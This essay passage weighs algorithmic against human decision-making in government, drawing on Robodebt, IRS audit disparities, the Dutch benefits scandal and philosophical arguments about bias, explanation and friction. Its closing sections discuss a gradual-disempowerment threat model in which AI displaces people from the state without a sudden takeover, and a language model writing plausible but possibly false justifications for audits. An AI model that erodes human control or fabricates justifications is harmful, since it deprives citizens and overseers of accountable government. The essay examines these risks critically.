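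The shortfall arose mainly because officials had overestimated both the number and average size of the debts, and because the online system failed. That failure meant the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. An estimate that assumes software will replace staff can therefore be wrong about the costs as well as the benefits.

The estimated loss does not include the harm to the people the government pursued. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them under the scheme. It did not try to estimate the wider costs to society.

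Stopping the scheme early would have saved money and prevented suffering. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. In March that year, a tribunal decided that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The department continued the scheme without appealing the decision. Officials at the Department of Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice when the Commonwealth Ombudsman first asked for it, and then misled the Ombudsman about the scheme. The commission also concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services had prevented consultants from delivering a critical report.

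A defender of algorithms could fairly say that Robodebt discredits only one bad rule. Before 2015, officials used tax data to look for overpayments, but they seldom relied on averaging, and usually did so only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that it was reliable. A mismatch between two sets of records can be a good reason to investigate, but under Robodebt it was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

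Robodebt is stronger evidence against trusting a government's own forecast of what a system will save. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the responsible agencies document the assumptions and data behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department so it could test them. It also recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms of automated systems available to independent experts. Anyone deciding whether to stop a system could ask for the same documentation and expert access.

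The cost has kept rising. A settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million, but the royal commission then found evidence that officials might have known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims sought to reopen the case. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. If the government pays the full amount, the net loss will be about A$1.1 billion.

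About 125,000 people have registered claims, according to SBS. Most can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people whose money the government wrongly took, and A$1,000 for certain others who can show that the scheme harmed them. An individual assessment may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027. The first payments for individually assessed claims are due in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

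## Comparing algorithms with officials on bias and on giving reasons

A government that stops using an algorithm usually has to hand the decisions back to officials, so it is fair to compare the algorithm with those officials rather than with an ideal official who has no prejudices and explains everything. Officials may treat some groups worse than others, and the reasons they give for a decision may have little to do with why they made it.

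### Zarsky's case for limiting discretion

Danaher draws on Tal Zarsky when he says that algorithms might be fairer than officials. Danaher's *Equality, Fairness and the Threat of Algocracy* (2014) sets out Zarsky's argument in two premises. The first is that, other things being equal, it is better if public decisions do not arbitrarily target particular groups. The second is that decisions guided by automated prediction are less likely to target groups arbitrarily than decisions guided by people. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, governments should prefer automated prediction, provided that it works at all.

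The second premise relies on psychological research into implicit bias. People who sincerely reject racism may still associate minorities with crime or dishonesty, and they can act on the association without noticing. A customs officer who stops travellers on instinct has many chances to do this. If software chose the travellers and the officer could rarely overrule it, her instincts would matter much less. Zarsky writes that such automation "protects minorities and other weaker groups".

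Zarsky also suggests that majorities might dislike automation because officials seldom suspect their members wrongly, and those who are wrongly suspected can appeal to someone who is likely to sympathise. Automation would remove this advantage, so more of the burden of searches and audits would fall on them. This may be true of some opponents, but it is a guess about their motives and does not answer their objections. It is also a poor explanation of several campaigns against real systems. Disabled people on low incomes fought the care algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas. SyRI covered only so-called problem districts, and an algorithm can spread burdens evenly only if the government uses it on everyone.

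The usual reply to Zarsky is that bias gets into the software too. Barocas and Selbst (2014) point out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that a system that learns from past decisions can inherit the prejudices of the people who made them. Even accurate data may record the effects of wider discrimination. Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument because programmers can also introduce bias when they translate a task into steps and the steps into code.

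Deleting race from the data does not eliminate racial bias. Yang and Dobbie found that nearly all the inputs to such algorithms are correlated with race, so the remaining inputs can act as proxies for it. They propose two statistical corrections that they say work even when every input is correlated with race.

Danaher also warns that if people can understand a system well enough to shape it, their biases may return, so comprehensibility and fairness may conflict. But people can understand a rule without having the power to change it. An agency could publish its audit criteria and still forbid individual auditors to depart from them.

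### Bias and inconsistency among officials

Good evidence supports the first half of Zarsky's comparison, that human discretion is unreliable. Chomanski cites research showing that juvenile court judges passed harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly lost, and that a defendant's looks affected the length of the sentence. In one experiment, legal professionals proposed longer sentences after rolling a high number on a pair of dice. The best-known finding is that judges are more lenient just after a meal break, but critics have argued that the order of the cases could explain it.

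A more serious problem is that the outcome can depend on which official decides the case. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared American immigration judges who heard similar claims. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%.

Caseworkers have a similar record. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination in Multiphase Systems*, studied more than 200,000 reports of child maltreatment that were assigned more or less at random to call screeners and investigators. Reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children who faced the same risk at home. Most of the gap arose from investigators' decisions. Investigators may also have harmed white children, since they seem to have left some in dangerous homes.

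According to *An Uneasy Dance with Data* (2019), prosecutors are liable to rely on stereotypes because they must deal with cases quickly, with poor information, and fall back on their own limited experience.

None of this proves that an algorithm would do better, particularly one trained on the decisions of the same judges and caseworkers. But any discrimination by an algorithm may be easier to detect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues observe in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that people accused of discrimination may lie about it or not know that they have discriminated. An investigator can run a program again with one fact about the defendant changed, such as race, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the case. This advantage depends on developers keeping proper records and on someone outside the agency having access to them.

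### Race and tax audits

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so its software cannot use race directly. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods, using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The researchers checked their method on taxpayers whose race was known from other records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Audits are rare, so the gap was about one percentage point.

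Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports working people on low incomes. Claimants of any race are more likely to be audited than most taxpayers, but that does not fully explain the gap, because Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Black claimants made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

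To find out why, the researchers simulated different ways of selecting claimants. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which showed what the IRS would have found in returns it did not normally examine. The IRS's main programme for these claimants looked for people who had claimed too much credit. When the researchers set their own model to do the same, it selected Black claimants more often than others, but it selected them less often than others when they set it to find the most unpaid tax of any kind.

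The two aims lead to audits of different people. The claimants who owed the most were disproportionately not Black, and had often hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. Black claimants more often broke the rules about which children a person may claim. Investigating business income costs more per audit, but in the simulation it uncovered more unpaid tax.

The disparity therefore came largely from a policy decision about which errors to pursue. Human auditors given the same instructions would probably have produced a similar gap, so replacing the software with people would not have been enough to remove it.

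The software did add to the problem. The gap was larger than differences in overclaiming could explain. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) attributed the gap to outdated models and missing data, since the IRS more often lacked the records that link Black parents to their children. GAO found that the IRS reviewed the system regularly but did not consider whether its data and assumptions might cause unintended bias, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*.

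In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Congress that the agency's own research had confirmed the general findings. He promised far fewer audits of the credit (Werfel 2023). The agency had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting cases.

The number of these audits fell in the 2024 fiscal year. But in May 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. The IRS had also shifted more audits to people with high incomes, but Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Increased High-Income Taxpayer Audits in 2024, TIGTA Says* (2025) reported that staff cuts would probably limit this shift. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and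 the poorest*, found that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. That finding doesn't directly measure racial differences, so it remains unclear whether the changes have narrowed the gap.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, both an algorithm and officials discriminated against parents who claimed childcare benefit. The government pays this benefit in advance and reclaims any money the parents were not entitled to. In 2013, after news that a gang had claimed other benefits in the names of Bulgarians, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.

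The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority began using a model that learned from earlier applications and gave new ones a risk score. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high, so they did not know what they were supposed to check.

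Officials discriminated without the model too. When they suspected some people of one nationality of fraud, they sometimes pulled the records of others with the same nationality. A special team also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, without first establishing that those parents had done anything wrong. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

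The worst financial harm came from a repayment rule. For example, a mother who received €10,000 in a year but could not prove that she had paid her own €200 contribution had to return the full €10,000. The tax authority believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Officials could also refuse a repayment plan to anyone they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

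Parents who asked what they had done wrong often could not get an answer. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully, but her superiors did not follow her advice. When parents obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

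A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000 before it resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 victims.

The model counted foreign citizenship against applicants, a clear example of bias in a system's design, and people often blame the scandal on a racist algorithm. But banning the model would have left the fraud team and the repayment rule in place. The case also gives Zarsky little support, because the model did not protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and the officials who reviewed its scores did not prevent it from harming them.

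### Why measures of fairness conflict

People who agree that a system should treat groups equally may still disagree about what to equalise. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson describes a 2016 report by the news outlet ProPublica that COMPAS, a program that estimates defendants' risk, was biased against Black people. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

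Both statements can be true at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that connects four quantities:

false positive rate = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m)

Here b is the base rate, the share of a group who will be rearrested; v is the share of flags that are correct; and m is the miss rate, the share of future rearrests that the system fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of people who will not be rearrested but are flagged.

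The formula comes from counting people in a group of N. The system correctly flags bN(1 − m) of them. A share v of all flags are correct, so there are (1 − v)/v mistaken flags for each correct one. Multiplying bN(1 − m) by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that number by the (1 − b)N people who will not be rearrested gives the false positive rate.

Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of a system's flags are correct (v = 0.6) and it misses 30% of future rearrests (m = 0.3). The groups differ only in their base rates of rearrest.

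| | Group A (b = 0.5) | Group B (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 233 | 140 |
| Will not be rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | about 47% | 20% |

Harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as harmless people in group B are. To bring group A's rate down to 20%, the court would have to let v or m differ between the groups. If it kept v at 0.6, the system would have to miss 70% of future rearrests in group A, against 30% in group B. If it kept m at 0.3, about 78% of the flags in group A would have to be correct, against 60% in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

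The identity is arithmetic, so it also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe. A legislature that abolishes a risk score because its false positives are unequal will face the same conflict when judges decide alone. It may not notice, because courts rarely record each judge's predictions in a form that anyone can check. With an algorithm, lawmakers can at least debate which inequality to accept and then measure whether the algorithm's results match their choice.

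But an agency cannot use the identity to excuse every disparity. Its figures for b may be wrong, because arrest records are an imperfect measure of crime. It may also be looking for the wrong thing. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, and could have reduced that gap by changing what it programmed the software to detect.

### Chomanski's queens

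Chomanski challenges the view that being able to explain themselves gives officials a clear advantage over opaque software. The argument uses five stories in which Queen Oona is trying you for a serious crime.

1. The ideal queen weighs the evidence carefully, convicts you, and explains her reasons accurately in terms that you can understand. You have no complaint about how she conducted the trial.
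2. The non-ideal queen is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. She has irrational biases, and also wants to please the nobles and enrich her family. Chomanski thinks real judges are more like this, and that people have to put up with her if they want any justice at all.
3. The advised queen has the same faults, but consults a sage who states whether you are guilty and how confident she is, and never explains why. Oona makes the final decision. Independent auditors find that she is more accurate with the sage than without her.
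4. The queen with know-how has worked with the sage for years and developed a skill she cannot put into words. Some verdicts simply feel right to her, and they usually are. She is now much more accurate than she was when she first had the sage's advice.
5. The deferring queen learns from the auditors that the sage is more accurate alone than the two of them together. She gives way whenever they disagree, and becomes exactly as accurate as the queen with know-how.

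Chomanski expects readers to prefer the third queen to the second and the fourth to the third. The fourth and fifth queens are equally accurate, and each gives some verdicts she can't explain. He argues that if you accept the fourth, you should accept the fifth. The sage clearly stands for an opaque algorithm. By the same argument, governments could let officials defer to such an algorithm, as long as they were reasonably sure it was more accurate than the officials.

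Judges' stated reasons for sentences do not reliably indicate what influenced them, according to a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer (2010). Chomanski cites the review to answer the possible objection that using an opaque program gives up the explanations real judges provide. In one of the studies reviewed, judges setting bail said they had considered many things, including the defendant's ties to the community, but the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their decisions. Another study found that most judges sentencing offenders followed a simple rule that rarely matched their own account. Comparing an opaque program with the ideal queen therefore means comparing it with an official whom defendants are unlikely to meet.

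### Whether accepting the queen means accepting the machine

The argument depends on the step from the fourth queen to the fifth, and there are good reasons to resist it. Chomanski holds that the two don't differ in any other respect that matters, but the queen with know-how still makes up her own mind. If your lawyer points out that a witness was lying, the queen can reconsider, even if she can't fully explain how. The deferring queen has promised to follow the sage, so your lawyer has to persuade someone who never explains what would change her verdict.

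Also, people probably would not accept the fourth queen. Patients may trust a doctor's hunch, but they can usually refuse the treatment. If a judge sent someone to prison and could say only that the verdict felt right, the defendant would have strong grounds for appeal. Chomanski can reply that real judges do much the same and hide it behind respectable reasons, but this criticism of judges could equally lead to stricter scrutiny of them.

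The stories also depend on auditors who know how often the queen and the sage are right. A real court has no independent record of who was guilty. In tax cases, a thorough audit can usually establish whether someone underpaid, so Chomanski's argument is more convincing for choosing whom to audit than for convicting people. An agency must still show that its own system is accurate. Chomanski also sets aside whether greater accuracy comes with greater bias, so the stories cannot justify a system like the Dutch one.

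A government that accepts skilled judgments its officials can't explain is therefore committed to accepting an opaque machine only if accuracy was its sole reason for accepting those judgments. Someone who trusts an experienced judge partly because she can listen, reconsider and answer for her decision can consistently refuse the machine.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make the comparison more carefully in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect critics of a double standard, expecting more transparency from algorithms than anyone gets from people. When a judge explains why she refused bail, she cites her aims and beliefs, such as her belief that the defendant would flee. Nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should be of the same everyday kind, and that requiring an account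 of a model's inner workings is too strict.

The critics are right about that demand, which would not help most defendants anyway. Danaher's standard avoids the criticism because it requires factors that people can examine and dispute, which is closer to what a judge provides. An agency that cannot supply even those factors is not being held to a double standard.

Defenders of officials can add that reasons have uses besides describing an official's thinking. An appeal court can check a judge's written reasons and overturn the decision if the reasons conflict with the law or the evidence doesn't support them, even if something else moved the judge. The next defendant can also cite those reasons. A taxpayer can ask an auditor a question that no designer foresaw, such as why the agency ignored a similar business next door. If the auditor lies or refuses to listen, her superiors can discipline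 her.

This reply is weaker than it was when Zerilli and colleagues wrote, because software can now produce reasons too. A tax agency could have a language model write a fluent justification for every audit and answer the taxpayer's questions. The justification might have nothing to do with why the selection software chose her, but the same is true of many judges' reasons. The remaining difference is responsibility. Somebody has to be obliged to cancel the audit if the justification is false, and to face consequences for refusing. A language model cannot take on that obligation.

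Officials can explain their decisions, but the Dutch parents questioned theirs for years without success. It took journalists, members of parliament and witnesses under oath to get answers. If an agency defends human decisions because people can be held responsible, it should be able to say who would hold them responsible and how soon a parent could expect a reply.

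## Reasons to refuse a system that works well

Suppose that a tax agency's audit software finds more evasion than auditors do, that it is fair by whichever measure the legislature chose, and that somebody has a duty to cancel mistaken audits. Error and bias are then no reason to refuse it. The remaining objections concern what happens to a state and its citizens when officials no longer do the state's work or deal with the public.

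### Officials who can say no

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) that too much efficiency may be incompatible with liberal democracy. A government's orders pass through many people before they affect anyone. Officials argue with each other, challenge their superiors and delay decisions they oppose, and judges block some orders. Livermore calls this friction and thinks it protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. The framers of the US Constitution deliberately created friction by dividing power among institutions, but they assumed that people would staff those institutions.

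Livermore thinks that in a liberal democracy even an elected government should meet some resistance from the people who carry out its orders. Such resistance is usually regarded as a problem, because in the standard theory officials are agents who should do what their principal, the legislature, wants. But a new government that wants to audit its political opponents needs managers to pass on the order, auditors to open the files and lawyers to defend the cases, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If software selects the taxpayers and sends the letters, the government may need only the few people who can change the settings.

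Livermore distinguishes algocracy, in which algorithms support administration within genuinely human institutions, from what he calls algoarchy. In an algoarchy, nobody is left who could resist, and authority flows smoothly from a few people at the top. Danaher's broader definition of algocracy covers both.

Keeping a person in the loop is not enough to prevent algoarchy. Livermore pictures "isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'", who may be entitled to reject a recommendation but have no colleagues to argue with and little hope of changing a policy. He wants institutions in which people often contest decisions, and he thinks this matters even in dull areas of government. A disability caseworker can respond to a claimant's circumstances, and an official who issues environmental permits can listen to informal complaints from local residents. Public contracts, which Albania plans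 to award by AI, can help a new community begin to gain political influence.

The best reply is that friction protects bad causes as well as good ones. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, southern officials objected, delayed and disobeyed for years. Livermore admits that discretion lets an official steer a contract to a relative, and that a defendant's sentence can depend on who prosecutes. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) cites a study of one US Social Security Administration office, where the share of disability claims granted by the fifteen most active judges ranged from less than 10% to more than 90%, so the judges' independence did not help claimants who came before the harshest of them.

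Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, also disputes the idea that friction serves democracy. Much of administrative law exists to control officials' discretion, so he thinks software that faithfully carried out a statute would fulfil the law's aims. Designers can set the software's goal directly instead of relying on thousands of officials who may shirk, take bribes or side with the industries they regulate. The designers also need a goal precise enough to program, which may force legislators to decide what they want. This argument assumes that the designers answer to the public, while Livermore is concerned with how to restrain a government when they don't.

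Human officials may also fail to restrain the state. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, recalls Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, who processed deportation orders for the Nazis as dutifully as other civil servants collected taxes. In the Dutch benefits scandal and in Robodebt, government lawyers warned agencies that their actions might be unlawful, but the agencies carried on. The warnings at least left a record for later investigators, but resistance from officials is an unreliable protection.

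Livermore's claim that an algorithm "will always salute sharply" is too strong. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) describes how companies train language models to refuse some requests, and a state could use models that refuse unlawful orders. But whoever controls a model can retrain it, and one change can alter every copy at once. A government that wants its officials to break the law has to persuade or replace them one by one, and that difficulty is worth preserving even though officials often give in.

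### Rules that nobody can break

Citizens sometimes need to refuse too, and Lazar thinks algorithms can take away their chance to do so. Law mostly works by telling people what they may not do and punishing some of those who do it. A driver can break the speed limit and risk a fine. Lazar contrasts this with pre-emptive governance, in which those in power arrange things so that people cannot break the rule. For example, Meta could have forbidden users of its virtual world to grope each other's avatars, but instead it put a boundary around each avatar that others cannot cross.

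Like software, locks and walls prevent acts instead of punishing them. But people can climb a wall, and moving one is expensive. Software designers can change a limit cheaply and set a different one for each person.

Lazar argues that law has two "accidental virtues", publicity and resistibility, meaning benefits that arise from some practical limitation. He compares them to the fairness of insurance, where lucky people subsidise unlucky ones because nobody can tell in advance who will be which. Better genetic prediction could end that. Legislators must publish a law if they want people to follow it voluntarily, and publication lets critics read it too. Because law relies on people choosing to obey, they can also disobey in public and invite others to join them. Algorithmic government can work without publicity or resistibility.

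Suppose a city wants to keep protesters out of a square. If the council passes a ban, people can read it, march anyway and challenge it in court after the police arrest them. Now suppose the city's traffic software routes every bus and taxi, and plans no journeys to the square that day. Nobody breaks a law, so there is no arrest to photograph and no defendant to bring a test case. Some would-be protesters may blame the traffic and not realise that the city kept them away.

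Lazar explores an extreme version of the idea in a thought experiment called Pre-Emptopolis. Its residents spend most of their lives in a virtual world where they can do only what the designers allow. They cannot assault or rob each other, and software blocks any message that breaks the designers' rules. Political philosophers usually ask what gives a state the right to coerce people, or whether people have a duty to obey. In Pre-Emptopolis nobody needs to be coerced and nobody can disobey, but the residents can still ask what gave the designers the right to decide. Lazar also thinks that societies make moral progress partly by challenging their rules. If nobody can break a bad rule, people lose one of the main ways to get rid of it.

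Software that punishes people can have a similar effect if it catches nearly everyone. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give the example of Tesla's driving software, which the company had to recall in 2022 because it rolled through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police can use their discretion. If cameras and AI detected every breach and fined every driver, the law would become much harsher even if its wording stayed the same.

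Lazar answers much of this argument himself. He does not think algorithmic power is objectionable in itself. People gain too much from these systems to give them up, and somebody has to govern online spaces to stop the strong from preying on the weak. There are also rules that nobody has a good reason to break. A car that will not start for a drunk driver, for example, removes an option without suppressing dissent. A legislature could restore publicity by making agencies publish the limits they program. But publication would then depend on a deliberate choice, whereas law can hardly work without being published. Bullock and colleagues add that strict enforcement may expose outdated laws and lead to reform. Reform seems likely if most voters are fined, but less likely if the fines fall on an unpopular minority.

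Lazar's argument also leaves out many systems that governments use. He writes about software through which people deal with each other, such as social media and online markets, and expressly excludes tools that only inform officials, such as bail scores. A taxpayer whom an algorithm selects for audit may never learn the criteria, which reduces publicity, but she can still withhold her records and defend herself in court. Loss of resistibility becomes a problem when people can reach a public service only through software, as when an online benefits form rejects any answer its designers did not foresee.

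### Being heard by a person

Danaher fears that people will become recipients of decisions instead of agents who help make them. A claimant might receive the right benefit every month but have no part in setting the amount or the rule behind it. Accurate results do not remove this worry, and may make it worse by giving people less reason to get involved.

Sorota describes the loss as one of recognition, an idea that Francis Fukuyama took from Hegel to explain the appeal of liberal democracy. People want society to acknowledge them as free and equal, as well as to provide for them. An official can acknowledge them or insult them by failing to, but software can do neither. Sorota argues that a clear explanation would not help, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* contrasts older bureaucracies with algorithmic classification,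 where the people responsible are harder to find because they "disappear behind an algorithmic curtain". Sorota expects this to deepen the resentment of distant elites that already feeds populism. He does not want governments to give up AI, but he would accept slower decisions if people could take part in them and challenge them.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted. A child protection score may include the number of earlier reports about a family but not how a father speaks to his son. This second objection is weaker against language models, which can also read a caseworker's notes.

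Concerns like these have led to calls for a legal right to a human decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for such a right and found each inadequate, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. A machine may be more accurate, and a human decision does not guarantee that people can take part or hear reasons. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Huq finds no intrinsic moral objection to automated government, but accepts technical and practical grounds for limiting it. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one.

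In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq also warns that individual appeals can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose some students rightly receive low grades, and most of those who appeal have wealthy parents. Human reviewers might raise their grades by mistake, making the results less accurate. Huq would therefore concentrate on reviewing the tool's overall performance.

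This would help detect a systematic fault like the one in Britain's exam algorithm. But a tool can perform well overall and still be wrong about a particular student. Suppose it gives ten students the same grade and calculates a 90% chance that each deserves it. If nine do, the tool is perfectly calibrated, but the tenth student has the wrong grade, and a review of the tool will not show that hers is wrong.

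Coglianese also rejects a right to a human decision, because it would preserve the flaws of human judgement for the sake of one virtue, empathy. But he thinks empathy needs protection. When US courts decide what procedures a person is owed, they weigh the interest at stake, the risk of error and the cost to the government. A cheap and accurate automated system should do well on this test, because whether anyone listened to the person is not a factor. Under Coglianese's proposed "right to human empathy", software could make the decision, but in serious cases the agency would have to offer contact with a person who would listen and help. He thinks automation could free staff for this, and cites a report that US federal employees spend only about 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

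An official who listens kindly but cannot change anything offers people comfort but no agency. When Arkansas cut home care for disabled people, they needed someone who could restore their hours. Coglianese's proposal therefore addresses Sorota's concern better than Danaher's. It would address both if the official could reopen the decision, but then it would start to resemble the right that Coglianese and Huq reject.

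The Regulatory Review's article on Huq suggests that the public may eventually prefer decisions made by AI. That would weaken any argument that relies on how people feel about machines. Danaher's worry would remain, because someone who is content to be a recipient has still stopped being an agent.

### Power in fewer hands

Bullock and colleagues consider what would happen if governments had artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only between a state strong enough to suppress society (a "despotic Leviathan") and one too weak to keep order or protect rights (an "absent Leviathan").

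A government could use AGI to watch people continuously and replace most of its officials. Unless the government deliberately built in ways to share control, very few people would end up making the decisions. This could happen even if the software did exactly what they wanted.

Bullock and colleagues think, however, that if AGI did most government work better and more cheaply, good government would almost require using it. A state that refused might become too weak to control companies and criminals that did use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* supports this view with history, arguing that individual rights and the rule of law have depended on strong central governments able to raise taxes and administer their territory.

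This is a good argument against a weak state, but it does not justify putting all of a strong state's power under one command. A country could give its tax agency, police and courts capable software and still keep the systems separate, with different people in charge of each. It would lose some efficiency, and officials would have to resist the temptation to connect them.

### Losing the ability to turn back

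The most far-reaching objection is that many systems, each acceptable on its own, could be harmful in combination. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because people vote, but also because states need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of the government's work, any state could be in that position. Elections might continue but matter less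 and less.

People can lose their power over the state without anyone planning it. A department automates claims because claimants are waiting. A ministry uses AI to draft complicated laws, and the army adopts it because rival armies have. Each decision may be sensible, but together they make the state less dependent on people, who then have less power to make it change course. An agency that has lost its trained staff will find it hard in practice to withdraw a system. Kulveit and colleagues fear a worse outcome, in which the public can no longer make the agency try.

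Some remedies could add to the problem. If AI replaces many workers, a government could tax AI companies and support the unemployed. This would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Accommodation carries a similar risk, because good safeguards make each system easier to accept, so governments may adopt more systems. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) warns of a related danger as AI becomes part of how courts decide cases.

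Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, possibly before the feared technology arrives. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

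British students overturned their algorithmic grades within days, which gives this reply some support. But their government needed their parents' votes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that kind of leverage will weaken, so past victories cannot settle the question. Jedlička also overstates what Kulveit and colleagues omit. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies and states with a stake in AI would use their growing power to shape policy and opinion.

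A more damaging problem for using this argument to support resistance is that Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more burdensome a limit is, the greater the incentive to get around it, and a country that refuses alone may fall behind countries that do not. They think intervention is still possible, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

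The argument needs a test, because it predicts a slow loss of power during a time of good services and economic growth. Almost anything could seem to confirm it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes, how large a role AI plays in law, policy and security, and how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The first two could rise without anyone losing control. The third comes closer to the point, and it suggests some more specific evidence to look for:

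- Attempts to withdraw systems fail more often as reliance on AI grows, even when courts, legislators and most voters support them.
- Officials accept more of a system's recommendations, including ones that later checks find to be wrong.
- Public opinion has less effect on policy in automated areas of government than in similar areas where people still decide.
- Governments that come to rely less on taxing people's work cut back rights or public services.

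It would count against the argument if agencies often succeeded in withdrawing systems they had relied on heavily. Redden and colleagues' list of stopped systems cannot show how often this happens, because it includes no failed attempts. Idaho's long struggle over its budget tool is better evidence that systems are hard to replace than that citizens have lost their leverage, since the court protected the families' budgets.

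### Where refusal is justified

None of these arguments justifies refusing algorithms in every public decision. Livermore accepts that algorithms are tolerable in some government functions. His case is strongest where the state arrests, detains or deports people, because an official who stalls may keep someone free. It is weaker where the state owes people benefits or services, since a delayed disability payment hurts the claimant. Livermore values caseworkers' discretion in these cases too, but it helps only claimants who get a sympathetic caseworker.

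Lazar's argument supports refusing systems that prevent protest, speech or other conduct that people reasonably disagree about, but it gives little reason to refuse an ignition lock that stops drunk people from driving. The claim to be heard by a person matters most when a decision depends on judging someone's character or circumstances, as in sentencing or taking a child into care. It matters little for most people applying for a parking permit. The danger of concentrated power is a reason to refuse any single system that would control the police, the army and tax collection together, however efficient.

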